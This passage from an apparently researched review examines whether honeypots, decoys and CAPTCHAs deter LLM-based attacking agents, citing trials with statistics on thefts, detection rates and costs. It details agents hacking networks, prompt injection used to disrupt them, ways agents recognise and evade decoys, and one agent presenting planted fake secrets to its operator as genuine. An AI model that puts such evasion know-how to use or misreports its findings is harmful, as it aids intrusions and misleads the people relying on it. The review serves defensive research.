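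### Distorted words and the programs that learned to read them

Websites have run a similar but much larger experiment with CAPTCHAs, automatic tests that most people pass and current programs fail, such as reading a distorted word. The distortion is a form of noise injection rather than a decoy. The test gives an attacker ideal feedback, because the attacker's program finds out at once whether it has passed.

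The inventors of the CAPTCHA expected attackers to learn and counted that as a benefit. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, proposes basing each test on an unsolved problem in AI. Websites can use the test to tell people from programs until somebody breaks it, and whoever does has solved a useful problem. The paper also assumes that attackers know exactly how the test works, apart from the random numbers used to generate each puzzle, and few honeypots would work if attackers knew that much about them.

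Von Ahn and colleagues had two answers to attackers who improve. A website can switch to a new kind of puzzle. Since visitors have only a short time to answer, a solver built later can't undo the protection the old kind gave. Or, while people still do better than programs, the website can ask for several puzzles in a row. A program that passes one puzzle in ten passes two in a row only 1% of the time. The website needs more puzzles as the gap between people and programs shrinks, just as an attacker needs more samples to detect a weaker tell. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, the number of puzzles needed rises up to a hundredfold, for real visitors as well as programs.

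Programs that could solve CAPTCHAs appeared quickly. By early 2004, Jitendra Malik and Greg Mori had one that passed Yahoo's test more than 80% of the time. Von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) called this "extremely encouraging" in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*. *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions reported success rates of up to 60% against the test on Microsoft's Hotmail. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) reached 99.8% accuracy on the hardest distorted text in Google's reCAPTCHA. A year later, Google stopped using distorted text as a standalone test. Shet (2014) announced in *Are you a robot?* that reCAPTCHA would assess visitors mainly by their behavior before, during and after the test, and show puzzles to those it could not confidently classify.

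CAPTCHAs only partly trained the programs that beat them. Goodfellow and colleagues used millions of CAPTCHA images, but they worked at Google, which makes the puzzles and knows the answers. Their network was also very similar to one they had built to read house numbers in street photographs, which had already helped Google extract close to 100 million house numbers for its maps. Malik and Mori fit von Ahn's argument better, since they wrote their program in response to the test. A defender who relies on a task machines can't do is vulnerable to progress anywhere in AI, whether or not attackers practice on the test.

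The image puzzles that followed, in which visitors pick out the squares showing a bus or a bicycle, show more clearly how a solver can learn from the puzzles it meets. One earlier solver, trained on 14,000 labeled images, was nearly perfect on the 13 kinds of object it was trained on but useless on any other. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, paired that solver's fast image classifier with a slower general model that can reason about pictures. When the classifier is unsure, the general model answers, and its answer becomes a training label for the classifier. The classifier typically learns a new kind of object after one or two puzzles, without human labeling. Together, the two models get 85.4% of images right.

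Salman and Bicakci then tested a defense that alters the images with noise calculated to fool the classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, while the general model still got 75% right. Training the classifier on the general model's labels brought its accuracy back to 65%, compared with 71% when all the labels were correct. In a simulated year in which the defender recalculated the noise every month, the classifier recovered every time, and labels that were only about 70% correct worked as well as perfect ones. This is the best evidence that an attacker can learn from imperfect labels and keep up with a changing defense. However, it is a simulation, and the system never depended on the website for feedback because the general model could already do most of the task.

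AI models' results on CAPTCHAs are mixed. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. Four models read distorted text without error. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average pass rate across all ten kinds, at 90%, and the next best model averaged 74%. No model scored above 56% on a puzzle that requires clicking icons in the right order. Scores fell when the test also checked whether the agent's clicks and movements were consistent with actually solving the puzzle.

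A few months later an Anthropic security document described a powerful Claude model failing a simple odd-one-out picture test. The model went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired, according to a news account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported the same episode. One transcript isn't enough to tell how often such models fail, but it rules out the claim that CAPTCHAs no longer stop anyone.

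Both sides are now working on the remaining gap. *CaptchaArena* (2026) is a large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs, a direct example of the argument's sharing step. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes puzzles that people solve by intuition but that draw agents into long and costly planning. CAPTCHAs may now deter agents only by making them expensive to run. Salman and Bicakci report that Halligan, a solver built on a rented model, passes 68% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles at $2.40 per hundred solutions. That price might discourage someone from opening a million accounts, though it would hardly matter for one.

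CAPTCHAs need a lasting difference between what people and machines can do. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that nobody can prove such a difference exists, since the human brain is in a sense a program that passes. Decoys don't need this difference, because the defender only has to remember which asset is fake. The failure of distorted-text CAPTCHAs is therefore a warning about feedback and practice, but it doesn't imply that decoys must fail the same way.

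### What would defeat the argument

If attackers never find out which assets were decoys, they have no labels to learn from. A silent honeytoken comes close to this, as does a decoy that nobody can download and study. Judging by Salman and Bicakci's solver, a second, more capable model might still supply the labels that the defender withholds. But that model would already have to recognize decoys better than chance, and it may not if the decoys are good.

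If decoys have no lasting tell, labels teach the attacker only how common decoys are. Building honeypots from the real software removes one large group of tells, though invented customers may still look invented. Changing the decoys can also work if the tells are weak, because weak evidence builds up slowly. After 100 observations, a tell that appears in 60% of decoys and 50% of real systems moves the odds from even to only about 7 to 1. A tell that appears in 90% of decoys and 10% of real systems moves them further in three observations.

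Removing the intruder at first contact leaves it very little evidence. Even the 90% tell gives odds of only 9 to 1 from a single sighting, and the intruder has no chance to look for a second. But an operator with disposable agents can use each eviction to label a system as a decoy. About 15 evictions, compared with as many known real systems, would be enough to find the strong tell. Eviction therefore protects best when getting back in is hard, or when the defender replaces the exposed decoy with a different kind, so that the attacker's examples no longer apply.

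## Do AI attackers take the bait?

An AI attacker can learn from a decoy only if it touches one. In trials with LLM agents that had no special knowledge of honeypots, most agents touched decoys and many wasted a lot of effort on them. Results differ on whether decoys also kept the agents away from the real target. Much of this difference comes from where the defenders put the decoys, what else they did, and how capable the agents were.

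### The first trials

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for running attackers and defenders against each other on emulated company networks. One attacker, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to steal data ten times with no decoys on the network and ten times against each of three decoy set-ups. It succeeded twice without decoys and never with them. When decoys were present, 88% to 92% of its commands went to them.

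The wasted commands are good evidence that decoys raised the attacker's effort, but two thefts are too few to show that decoys prevented theft. Even without decoys, an agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Even with the thirty decoy runs pooled, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

Singer and colleagues also used scripted attackers. On a network modeled on the one in the 2017 Equifax breach, one arrangement of decoys delayed a script by 49%. It delayed a script given the network's layout in advance by only about 2.5%, because that script touched no decoys until it had stolen all the data. On another network, the defender leaked a false map, which slowed the informed script by about 55%. Passive decoys rarely stopped the scripts from finishing, but defenses that restored any machine that had touched a decoy often did.

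In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted ten pieces of misleading text in the logs, file names and settings of each of eleven practice machines of the kind used in hacking competitions. The attacker was PentestGPT, an LLM hacking tool, running GPT-4o. It found a first way into the machine in 19 of 33 runs without the planted text and in none of the 33 runs with it.

That is a large effect, but "eleven machines protected" overstates it. On six of the eleven, even without the defense, the agent failed at least one of the four stages of the attack in all three attempts, so those machines were in little danger of full compromise from this attacker. The evidence on full compromise comes from the other five, where the agent got in 11 times out of 15 without the defense.

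Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then tested attackers that knew about the traps. A warning in the agent's instructions cut the share of traps that worked from 84% to 1%, but only because the agent rejected 94% of harmless items as well as 99% of traps. By Bayes' rule, a rejection multiplied the odds that an item was a trap by only about 1.05. The warning made the agent reject more items without making it any better at telling traps from ordinary text.

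A vote among several detectors did better, rejecting 82% of traps but also 25% of harmless items. Each trap then worked 14% of the time. An agent facing ten traps would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one if its mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, since an agent that sees through one trap will tend to see through others like it.

Some decoys counterattack. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reported that its system, Mantis, was over 95% effective at disrupting attacking agents or compromising the machines they ran on. The agents used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models. Mantis depends on prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for instructions. Developers increasingly train models to resist it, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026). Counterattacks can also amount to hacking back, so many defenders can't use them.

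### A working exploit on the wrong copy

Roh and colleagues assumed that an agent's exploit may work before anyone can patch the flaw, so they tried to control which system the exploit would hit. Before any attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads a web application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. It isn't told where the flaw is. A second agent uses the list to design fake pages, fake credentials and hints that lead to them. Automatic checks reject any plan that would change how the real application behaves.

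A router made of ordinary fixed code monitors each visitor, so no defending model has to run during the attack. The router marks a visitor as a suspect after a recognizable attack pattern or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist. It marks them as a confirmed attacker if they touch a decoy, use a planted credential, or attack one of the places on the list. Once a visitor is confirmed, the router permanently sends their new requests to an isolated copy of the application that holds a different secret.

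| Attacker and tasks | Real compromises, no defense | Real compromises, with defense | Exploits that worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defense | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The result for Opus 4.8 probably overstates how well the defense works, because the team developed the defense on those tasks and against that attacker. The new tasks are a fairer test, and ARTEX did not compromise the real target on any of them. Nine of the forty defended ARTEX runs in the second row are missing or invalid, mostly because the agent had used a forbidden web tool. None of the invalid runs compromised the real target either. Across both sets, ARTEX made a valid attempt against the defense on 30 tasks that it had solved when they were undefended. It failed on all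 30, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.6%.

Detection also improved. The router confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests, or 27 seconds, on the original tasks and five requests, or 20 seconds, on the new ones. ARTEX's exploits worked somewhat less often on the copy than on the undefended original, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The protection depends on what happens in the few requests before confirmation. The planning agent's list included the flawed component in only 22 of 39 plans. Among the tasks that ARTEX could solve without the defense, the flaw was not on the list six times. Each time, the router still caught the agent through a decoy or an attack on another place on the list. In one of these runs, ARTEX first sent 31,409 requests to a page that did not exist. An agent that probes this widely is easy to catch, but one that went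 straight to an unlisted flaw might reach it before the router caught the agent.

Each attacker also had its own connection in the experiment, so the router never had to work out which requests belonged together. On the open internet, it would treat an attacker who changed identity as a new visitor. Roh and colleagues call the assumption that requests can be linked to one attacker their most exposed. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Planning cost a median of just over $2 per application and took between 7 and 16 minutes, though the defender also has to run the second copy.

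The trial also provides a little accidental evidence about memory, because all the ARTEX runs shared one database of addresses, services and credentials found in earlier tasks. In 22 of 176 recorded runs, the agent's tools returned records from an earlier attack on the same flaw. When Roh and colleagues left out the affected tasks, the defended groups still did far better than the undefended one. However, those records held what agents had found on servers, not lessons about decoys. None of these trials measured whether agents that had encountered decoys were better or worse at attacking the next network, so none shows a lasting loss of ability.

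### Decoys beside an open route

Most decoys don't cut the attacker off from the real target. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested one that leaves the real flaw exposed next to it. When an agent interacts with the decoy, an LLM writes replies that fit what the agent has just tried, and the decoy shows stronger signs of weakness if the agent continues. Eight publicly available hacking agents, each run with two models, made three attempts against each defense. They stole a planted file marker through the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defense and in 38 of 48 (79.2%) against AgentTrap.

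Agents still succeeded in 44 thefts against a simpler decoy that always gave the same fake reply. But that decoy was effective at making them use more time and tokens, and AgentTrap did not consistently make them use more. An agent that spends ten minutes on a fake can still return to the real flaw if it has time and tokens left, so defenders who want to waste an attacker's time and tokens may need different decoys from those who want to protect the target.

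Fixed lures seem to work less well on recent models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentSnare* that these lures affected, on average, fewer than a fifth of the steps taken by six models. But decoys that grew as the agent explored kept attackers away from every real target.

An agent may also never look at the decoy. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, a model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked a records service that had a fake backup file, a fake internal interface and a page that leaked a genuine key. The agent read the leaked key, exported the records in six requests, and never opened either decoy. It did the same in a second session, where the fake interface would have offered endless further leads.

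Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the usual case for decoys assumes the attacker keeps exploring. An agent that already has a working key has no reason to try others. Ghifiardi concluded that bait has to be where the attacker must look, so the main experiment put the planted key where the leak had been. Agents used the planted key in 19 of 20 sessions.

Placement also helps explain the gap between AgentTrap and Roh and colleagues' router. AgentTrap has to remain more attractive than the real flaw for the whole attack, while the router needs the attacking agent to make only one mistake, after which the agent's preferences no longer matter. The two teams used different tasks and mostly different agents, so the size of the gap can't be attributed to placement alone.

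### How long a fake can hold an agent

A decoy has to keep an intruder engaged if the defender wants to study it or buy time. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Honeyval* for honeypots in which an LLM makes up a web service's replies. They used sixteen applications and gave every attacking agent a concrete goal, such as deleting a table from a database. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, either in a simple in-house program or in the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The researchers told the agents that the target might be a honeypot and that they could report it and leave.

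The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the LLM-powered honeypots, compared with 30.7 to simple ones that followed fixed rules. They recognized most of the simple honeypots but only about 24% of the LLM-powered ones, on average. Gemini CLI had much higher detection rates than the others, but it labeled real applications as honeypots about as often, so its labels did little to distinguish the two.

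Agents usually detected the honeypot by noticing that a reply conflicted with an earlier one or with the service's published description. They also cited slow replies. The median reply took between 3 and 14 seconds, depending on the model behind the honeypot. Vero and colleagues cut this to 0.6 seconds with a faster model and to 0.2 seconds by also reusing stored replies. But Gemini CLI recognized these faster versions more often, in 50% and 79% of runs respectively, compared with 38% for the slower version.

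Giving the honeypot more ambitious goals also made agents more likely to detect it. When its instructions were to convince the attacker that the application was secure, the agents stayed for 102 requests on average, but their detection rate rose from 24% to 45%. When it tried prompt injection, detection rose to 50% and visits became shorter. A longer visit gives the defender more to study, but the agent can also check more replies against each other.

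On average, the agents cost about 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots did. The honeypots' model had to reprocess the whole conversation for each reply, so a more efficient design could widen the gap. Still, the ratio doesn't show that the attacker's cost is high enough to matter, since an attacker who expects to steal something valuable can afford to lose a few dollars on a honeypot.

*Honeyval* can't show whether decoys prevent real compromises, because its honeypots had no real target beside them. It does show that the agents were competent, since they succeeded in 59% to 99% of attempts on real applications with known flaws. Adding the warning about honeypots to their instructions made no consistent difference to these rates, unlike the paralysis that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues saw in GPT-4o. This contrast may mean that newer agents can watch for traps without giving up on real targets,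 but the warnings were different, and the *Honeyval* applications contained no planted text to deter an agent.

### What hardening would have done by itself

A comparison group with hardening alone separates the effect of the decoys from the effect of fixing the weakness. Let b be the theft rate with no defense, h the rate with hardening alone, and d the rate with hardening and decoys together. The total improvement is

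b − d = (b − h) + (h − d),

and only h − d belongs to the decoys. In Ghifiardi's main experiment, b was 20 out of 20, while h and d were both 0 out of 20, so h − d was zero. Without the hardened group, the paper would have shown a planted key cutting thefts from 100% to zero, and many readers would have credited the key.

Hardening left no thefts for the decoys to prevent, although zero out of twenty is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%. A better test would need an attack that hardening only partly stops, and many more runs. If hardening left 10% of attacks successful and decoys halved that to 5%, a trial would need about 430 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Perry had ten runs per group, and none of the others had close to 430.

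Roh and colleagues had in mind flaws that defenders don't know about and so can't harden a system against. Their method should therefore be compared with whatever else a defender could do on the same evidence, most obviously blocking the visitor. They did not run that comparison, and they acknowledge that their results don't show an advantage over blocking.

This gap matters because the router often needed no decoy to catch ARTEX. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, it confirmed ARTEX as an attacker when ARTEX attacked one of the listed places, and a filter could have blocked it then. The copy may still be better because it hides the mistake from the attacker. On the new tasks, ARTEX kept attacking for a median of about 25 minutes after the router had confirmed it.

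Ghifiardi's planted key let the system shut the attacker out, which closing the leak did not. Such a response can be fast. In a separate test on a cloud server, an intruder with a valid key logged in to a honeypot, and the system refused its next request for the records within about 0.3 seconds of the login starting. All 100 requests from a legitimate client still went through.

The same speed is dangerous when the alarm is false. The legitimate agent that Ghifiardi's system locked out had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Two runs are too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen, but one mistake is enough to make an irreversible response unwise. Ghifiardi's system locks a client out for 15 minutes, whereas the router that Roh and colleagues built would leave a customer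 wrongly confirmed as an attacker on the fake site.

The paper's own check for false alarms was reassuring but narrow. A harmless program followed links around the site after each of 117 runs, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker. But the program didn't log in, search or upload anything, as an AI assistant working for a customer would. Such an assistant might also pick up a stray credential.

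### Stronger agents lose less

The average fall in the AgentTrap trial hides large differences between models.

| Model | Thefts without a defense | Thefts against AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Two of the eight agents, both running the Flash model, account for five of the eight thefts that AgentTrap prevented. Without those two agents, thefts fall only from 41 of 42 to 38 of 42. AgentTrap also counterattacks by trying to obtain the attacker's own access key, and the same two agents gave theirs away in all six runs. The Claude models recognized the request as credential theft and refused. The Claude and DeepSeek models ran in different hacking programs, which may account for part of the difference. One of the programs, Strix, kept the key where the model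 could not reach it.

The clearest result in favor of deception comes from the trial by Roh and colleagues, in which ARTEX never reached the real target. But ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that did worst against AgentTrap. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the real target on five of 40 tasks, even though the team had designed the defense around that model. These trials did not include the models more capable than Opus 4.8 that were available by the end of 2026.

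A defense can also look effective because weak attackers fail for unrelated reasons. In Ghifiardi's session without decoys, the agent found the real key but kept trying wrong addresses until it ran out of time. In a later run with several agents, all 90 attempts to export the records went to an address that did not exist. Nobody stole anything in either case, and the decoys had little or nothing to do with it. The best protection against this mistake is a comparison group of attackers that face no defense and often succeed, as 46 of 48 did in the AgentTrap trial.

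The models also differed in what they told their operators. Roh and colleagues hid fake secrets among the decoys and checked whether the attacker passed them on as real. Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 defended runs, but ARTEX did in 30 of 110 valid runs. In 20 of those 30, ARTEX had no working exploit, so its operator would have received a worthless secret. In ten runs, ARTEX reported that some item was a decoy or trap, but in five of those ten it still presented another planted value as genuine.

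## Does recognizing a decoy change what the agent does?

An attacker gains little from learning to recognize decoys if it attacks them anyway. When answering a questionnaire, some models recognize a decoy and still choose to attack it. Roh and colleagues see a related pattern in the runs where ARTEX called one planted item a trap and reported another as genuine. In other experiments, recognition changed the agents' choices a great deal. Much seems to depend on what the agent stands to lose and on how its instructions or surrounding software direct it to handle a suspected trap. Agents can also be too suspicious, and defenders have begun to exploit that.

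### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 gave a questionnaire to 21 models from ten providers. Each model saw 174 pieces of text and marked the lines that looked worth attacking and those that looked like traps. Kahlhofer and colleagues had used the same method in *Honeyquest* (2024) with 35 professionals and 12 hacking competition players.

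*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Horizon3's summary of the results, reports 10,962 decisions, three for each pairing of model and text. The models attacked 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for people. When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 named traps 98% of the time and still attacked 73% of them. It avoided at most 27%, so its recognition–action gap was at least 71 percentage points.

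Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite gap. It named traps only 10% of the time but attacked 68% of them, so it may have left more traps alone than it named. Perhaps it passed over some because they looked useless.

Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between naming traps and attacking them was +0.08 (p = 0.73). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5, so Horizon3 overstates the result when it concludes that knowing whether a model recognized a trap reveals essentially nothing about whether it will resist. The correlation also compares models with one another, so it can't show whether a given model is less likely to attack the traps it has named. The two headline rates suggest it might be. If they count the same kind of decision, models attacked 73.4% of the traps they had named and more than 78.5% of the rest.

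Some of Horizon3's own examples don't fit the headline well. In one that does, a model called a password file an obvious honeypot and still marked it for attack. But Kimi K2.5 correctly identified some decoy lines and then attacked a different planted line, much as ARTEX did. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a trap it hadn't recognized, after reasoning that nothing in the text was "shaped like deliberate bait". Claude Opus 4.7 thought an old version number might belong to a honeypot but was "worth probing".

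Opus 4.7's argument has merit. Marking a line on a questionnaire carries no penalty, raises no alarm and takes no time away from other lines. Under the engagement rule, an attacker that risks nothing and needs almost no effort should attack anything that might be real.

The models marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses and 78.5% of the traps as targets, so their marks barely distinguished one from the other. People did only slightly better, marking 44% of the real weaknesses and 37% of the traps. The clearest difference is that the models marked about twice as many of both. This would also explain why traps distracted people from real weaknesses but had no statistically significant effect of that kind on the models, since a model that marks most of both has less need to choose between them.

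A working agent has to choose at least what to try first. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, an independent review of the study, hrbrmstr (2026) notes that each model answered in a single turn, from one fixed prompt, with no tools or memory. Prinos and colleagues themselves call for tests with full agents. The live agent in Ghifiardi's first experiment went past the optional decoys to a genuine leak. A questionnaire that lets a model mark both can't capture that behavior.

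More capable models may also resist bait better, although Horizon3 tells buyers in its summary that they don't. The share of traps attacked fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Two model families are thin evidence of a trend, and the newer models may simply mark fewer lines of every kind. Horizon3 sells security products, and it ends its summary by advising companies to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere.

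### An agent with notes

Cordeiro and colleagues came closer to a real attack. In their system, Rouxii, a model chooses which ready-made probes to run against a network, reads the output, and decides whether each service is real, a honeypot or absent. They used three open models that run on local hardware, and tested eleven arrangements of real and fake services twelve times each. They compared two groups of runs with the same models, probes and networks. In one group, the prompt also explained how to interpret known signs of the installed honeypots.

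Agents without the notes identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%), and agents with them identified 979 (97%). False alarms on real services fell from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142 (0.7%), though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 4%. The notes made the agents better at telling honeypots from real services, whereas the general warning that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave GPT-4o had made it reject nearly everything.

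Most of the improvement came from fake services that had no real counterpart in the experiment. The networks included both real and fake remote-login servers, but all their industrial equipment was fake, so an agent that called every industrial device a honeypot would have scored 100% on that part. On remote logins, where the test is fair, identification rose from 98 of 144 (68%) to 141 of 144 (98%), which is still a large gain but much smaller than the headline one.

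Agents without the notes almost always had evidence that they were dealing with a decoy. On the industrial services, their probes turned up known signs of one in 853 of 857 cases, compared with all 861 cases for agents with the notes. One model without the notes identified all 48 of the fake login servers it met but none of the 288 industrial honeypots. It could flag a decoy, but it evidently had detailed information about only the login server product and nothing useful about the others.

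So the experiment tests the use of supplied knowledge rather than learning. The prompt contained the tells and a rule for reaching a verdict from them, so the 97% mainly shows that these models can apply the rule. Cordeiro and colleagues repeated the runs to measure chance variation, not to let the agents build on earlier findings. The notes covered the same honeypots the researchers had installed, so the result can't be extended to decoys that a company writes for itself. The group without notes comes closer to learning, because in about 19% of cases its agents worked out for themselves that a service was behaving in ways a genuine one would not.

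The result therefore supports the sharing step in the argument that decoys train attackers, but it doesn't show whether agents can also find the tells.

At the end of each run, Cordeiro and colleagues also asked the agents what they would do next. Agents with notes proposed to attack 21% of the services they had identified as honeypots, and agents without notes 27%. Both rates are far below the 73.4% in Horizon3's questionnaire, although the models and the wording were different. After hearing that honeypots were present, agents with notes switched to avoidance for 40% of the services, real or fake, that they had previously proposed to attack, and agents without notes did so for 23%.

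But Cordeiro and colleagues also designed Rouxii so that its agents could attack the honeypots they found, by disabling them or corrupting the information they collect. When the software offered an agent the option to attack a honeypot it had identified, agents with notes accepted in 655 of 663 cases, and agents without notes in 140 of 195. The same models proposed attacking about a fifth of known honeypots in answer to one question, but chose to attack nearly all of them when the software made attacking part of their task. Recognizing a decoy doesn't by itself determine what an agent does next, and whoever builds the agent has a lot of control over that.

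### Leaving a decoy early

Xie and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, left less to the model's judgment. Their attacker was OpenAI's o3-mini with software that decided which machines deserved more of a limited budget. It faced 20 machines, of which 8 were honeypots and 12 were genuine and vulnerable. Before the agent attacks a machine, a fingerprinting tool gives the machine a score b between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looks. The software rejects machines that score below 0.5 and ranks the others by

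bV − (1 − b)P − μs,

where V is the severity of the machine's known weakness, P is a penalty for entering a honeypot, and s is the money already spent on that machine. The factor μ rises when the agent is spending too fast.

The first two terms have the same form as the engagement rule, with b in place of 1 − p and P in place of L, but Xie and colleagues warn that b is a score, not a calibrated probability. They set P at 0.438, the dollar cost of an average visit to a honeypot under a simple stopping rule. P therefore covers wasted model fees, and the formula leaves out any loss from getting caught.

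The first check rejected half of the honeypots and none of the genuine machines. A second check, after the agent has broken into a machine, looks for signs that the machine is fake and tells the agent to leave if it finds them. Without the second check, the agent wasted an average of $0.500 on each honeypot it entered. The second check cut this to $0.042, a reduction of nearly 92%, while the simple stopping rule had cut it only to $0.438.

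This large saving depends on a favorable assumption about containment, which means stopping an intruder from using a honeypot to reach other systems. The second check includes testing whether the machine can send data to the attacker's server. Xie and colleagues configured every genuine machine to allow this and every honeypot to block it, so the check classified all 16 of the cases it examined correctly. Outside the laboratory, careful companies also restrict outgoing connections from their genuine servers, and some honeypot operators permit a few connections in order to study the intruder. If a company blocks outgoing connections everywhere, the check no longer distinguishes honeypots from genuine machines, and this attacker would abandon real machines that it had already broken into.

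Over a whole attack with $5 to spend, the guided agent confirmed an average of 3.66 genuine machines, compared with 3.00 for a simpler agent that divided its money evenly and 2.33 for one that chose targets at random. The underlying attacker could break into only four of the twelve, so 3.66 is close to the maximum. But each average comes from only three runs, with totals of 11, 9 and 7 machines. With $1, all three agents did equally well.

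Better recognition of honeypots can explain only part of that lead. In the $5 runs, the guided agent wasted $0.18 on honeypots and the other two wasted $0.23 and $0.20, a difference too small to pay for many more machines. The agent seems to have gained more from knowing when to give up on any machine, real or fake. When Xie and colleagues removed the term that counts money already spent, the average fell from 3.66 machines to 0.33, even though the agent entered no honeypots.

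Model fees are also a poor measure for a defender who relies on alarms. In the $5 runs, the guided and random agents entered honeypots at the same rate, 58%, and the defenders in the experiment did not respond. On a monitored network, entering a honeypot reveals the agent even if it leaves after four cents' worth of work.

### How good recognition has to be

Suppose that half the assets on a network are decoys, and keep the values from the earlier example (V = 10, L = 30 and c = 1), which put the limit at 22.5% decoys. Now give the attacker Rouxii's notes, so that it identifies 97% of the decoys and wrongly rejects 0.7% of the real assets. Out of 1,000 assets, 15 decoys and about 497 real assets pass its check. The share of decoys among the assets it judges real is

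15 / (15 + 497) ≈ 2.9%,

far below the limit, and attacking pays again.

That calculation assumes the agent avoids every decoy it has identified. The last two rows of this table instead use the rates at which Rouxii's agents and Horizon3's models chose to attack things they had called traps.

| Attacker | Decoys among the assets it attacks | Average gain per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Does not screen | 50% | −11.0 |
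| Screens without notes | 46% | −9.4 |
| Screens with notes, avoids all identified decoys | 2.9% | +7.8 |
| Screens with notes, attacks 21% of identified decoys | 19% | +1.4 |
| Screens with notes, attacks 73.4% of identified decoys | 43% | −8.1 |

If the gap between recognizing a decoy and avoiding it were as large as in the questionnaire, the attacker would lose most of what it gains from the notes. With the smaller gap in Rouxii, attacking would only just be worthwhile. A defender shouldn't count on either gap, because the attacker's operator can close it with a few lines of ordinary code that keep the agent away from anything it has labeled a decoy. Xie and colleagues' software already does something similar.

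The defender could add more decoys, but against an agent with these error rates, decoys would have to make up about 91% of the network before attacking stopped being worthwhile. Using better decoys is more practical. If half the assets are decoys, attacking stops being worthwhile once the agent identifies fewer than about 71% of them. Rouxii's agents identified a much larger share, but they faced well-known free products whose tells were in the prompt. Agents identified the LLM-powered honeypots in *Honeyval* only about 24% of the time.

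The example also assumes that the attacker can screen assets without loss, although Rouxii's probes could set off an alarm inside a company's network. If probing a decoy incurs the full loss L, the attacker gains about 4.5 from real assets and loses 15 to alarms, on average, for each asset it examines. So the notes are most useful on the open internet.

### Too much suspicion

An agent that relies on a list of signs to identify decoys will also avoid a real machine that shows those signs. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong proposed making ordinary computers look like honeypots, as a kind of "vaccination". They reasoned that attackers avoid honeypots because honeypots expose the attackers' methods and are hard to launch further attacks from.

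*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) describes an experiment on a network of 40 machines, some real and some honeypots. The experimenters leave every machine with its default features in one condition, disguise only the honeypots in a second, and disguise both the honeypots and the real machines in a third. Comparing the second and third conditions shows what disguising the real machines adds, which comparing only "deception" with "no deception" would not isolate.

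Rouxii's notes would probably mislead an attacker on a network where real machines were disguised as honeypots. The agents applied the rule to 97% of the honeypots, and they might reject real machines at a similar rate if those machines had the same tells. An attacker who discovered the trick could stop trusting the tells, but would then have to guess which machines were real.

A defender may not need to alter the machines. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, tested whether a document would be enough. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 attacks by seven models on a simulated company's Amazon cloud accounts. Each agent started with limited access and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Every run, including the baseline, contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit then added nine other kinds of lure,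 separately and together, and ran each model about ten times in each set-up.

One lure was a fake penetration test report that labeled the real targets as canaries. With GPT-5.6 Cyber and three Chinese models (Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), runs that reached at least one objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, a drop too large to be chance. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets that they could have attacked. These agents avoided real targets that they mistook for decoys, so the effect did not come from recognizing decoys correctly.

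The report that called the real targets decoys did not slow every model. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, OpenAI's Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. This may be because the report also lists the real targets, which helps an agent that doesn't believe they are decoys. When Tracebit used all nine lures at once, Astra's average run went from 9 minutes to 81, but it still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. Claude Opus did so in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10. The other four models reached none in 40 runs combined.

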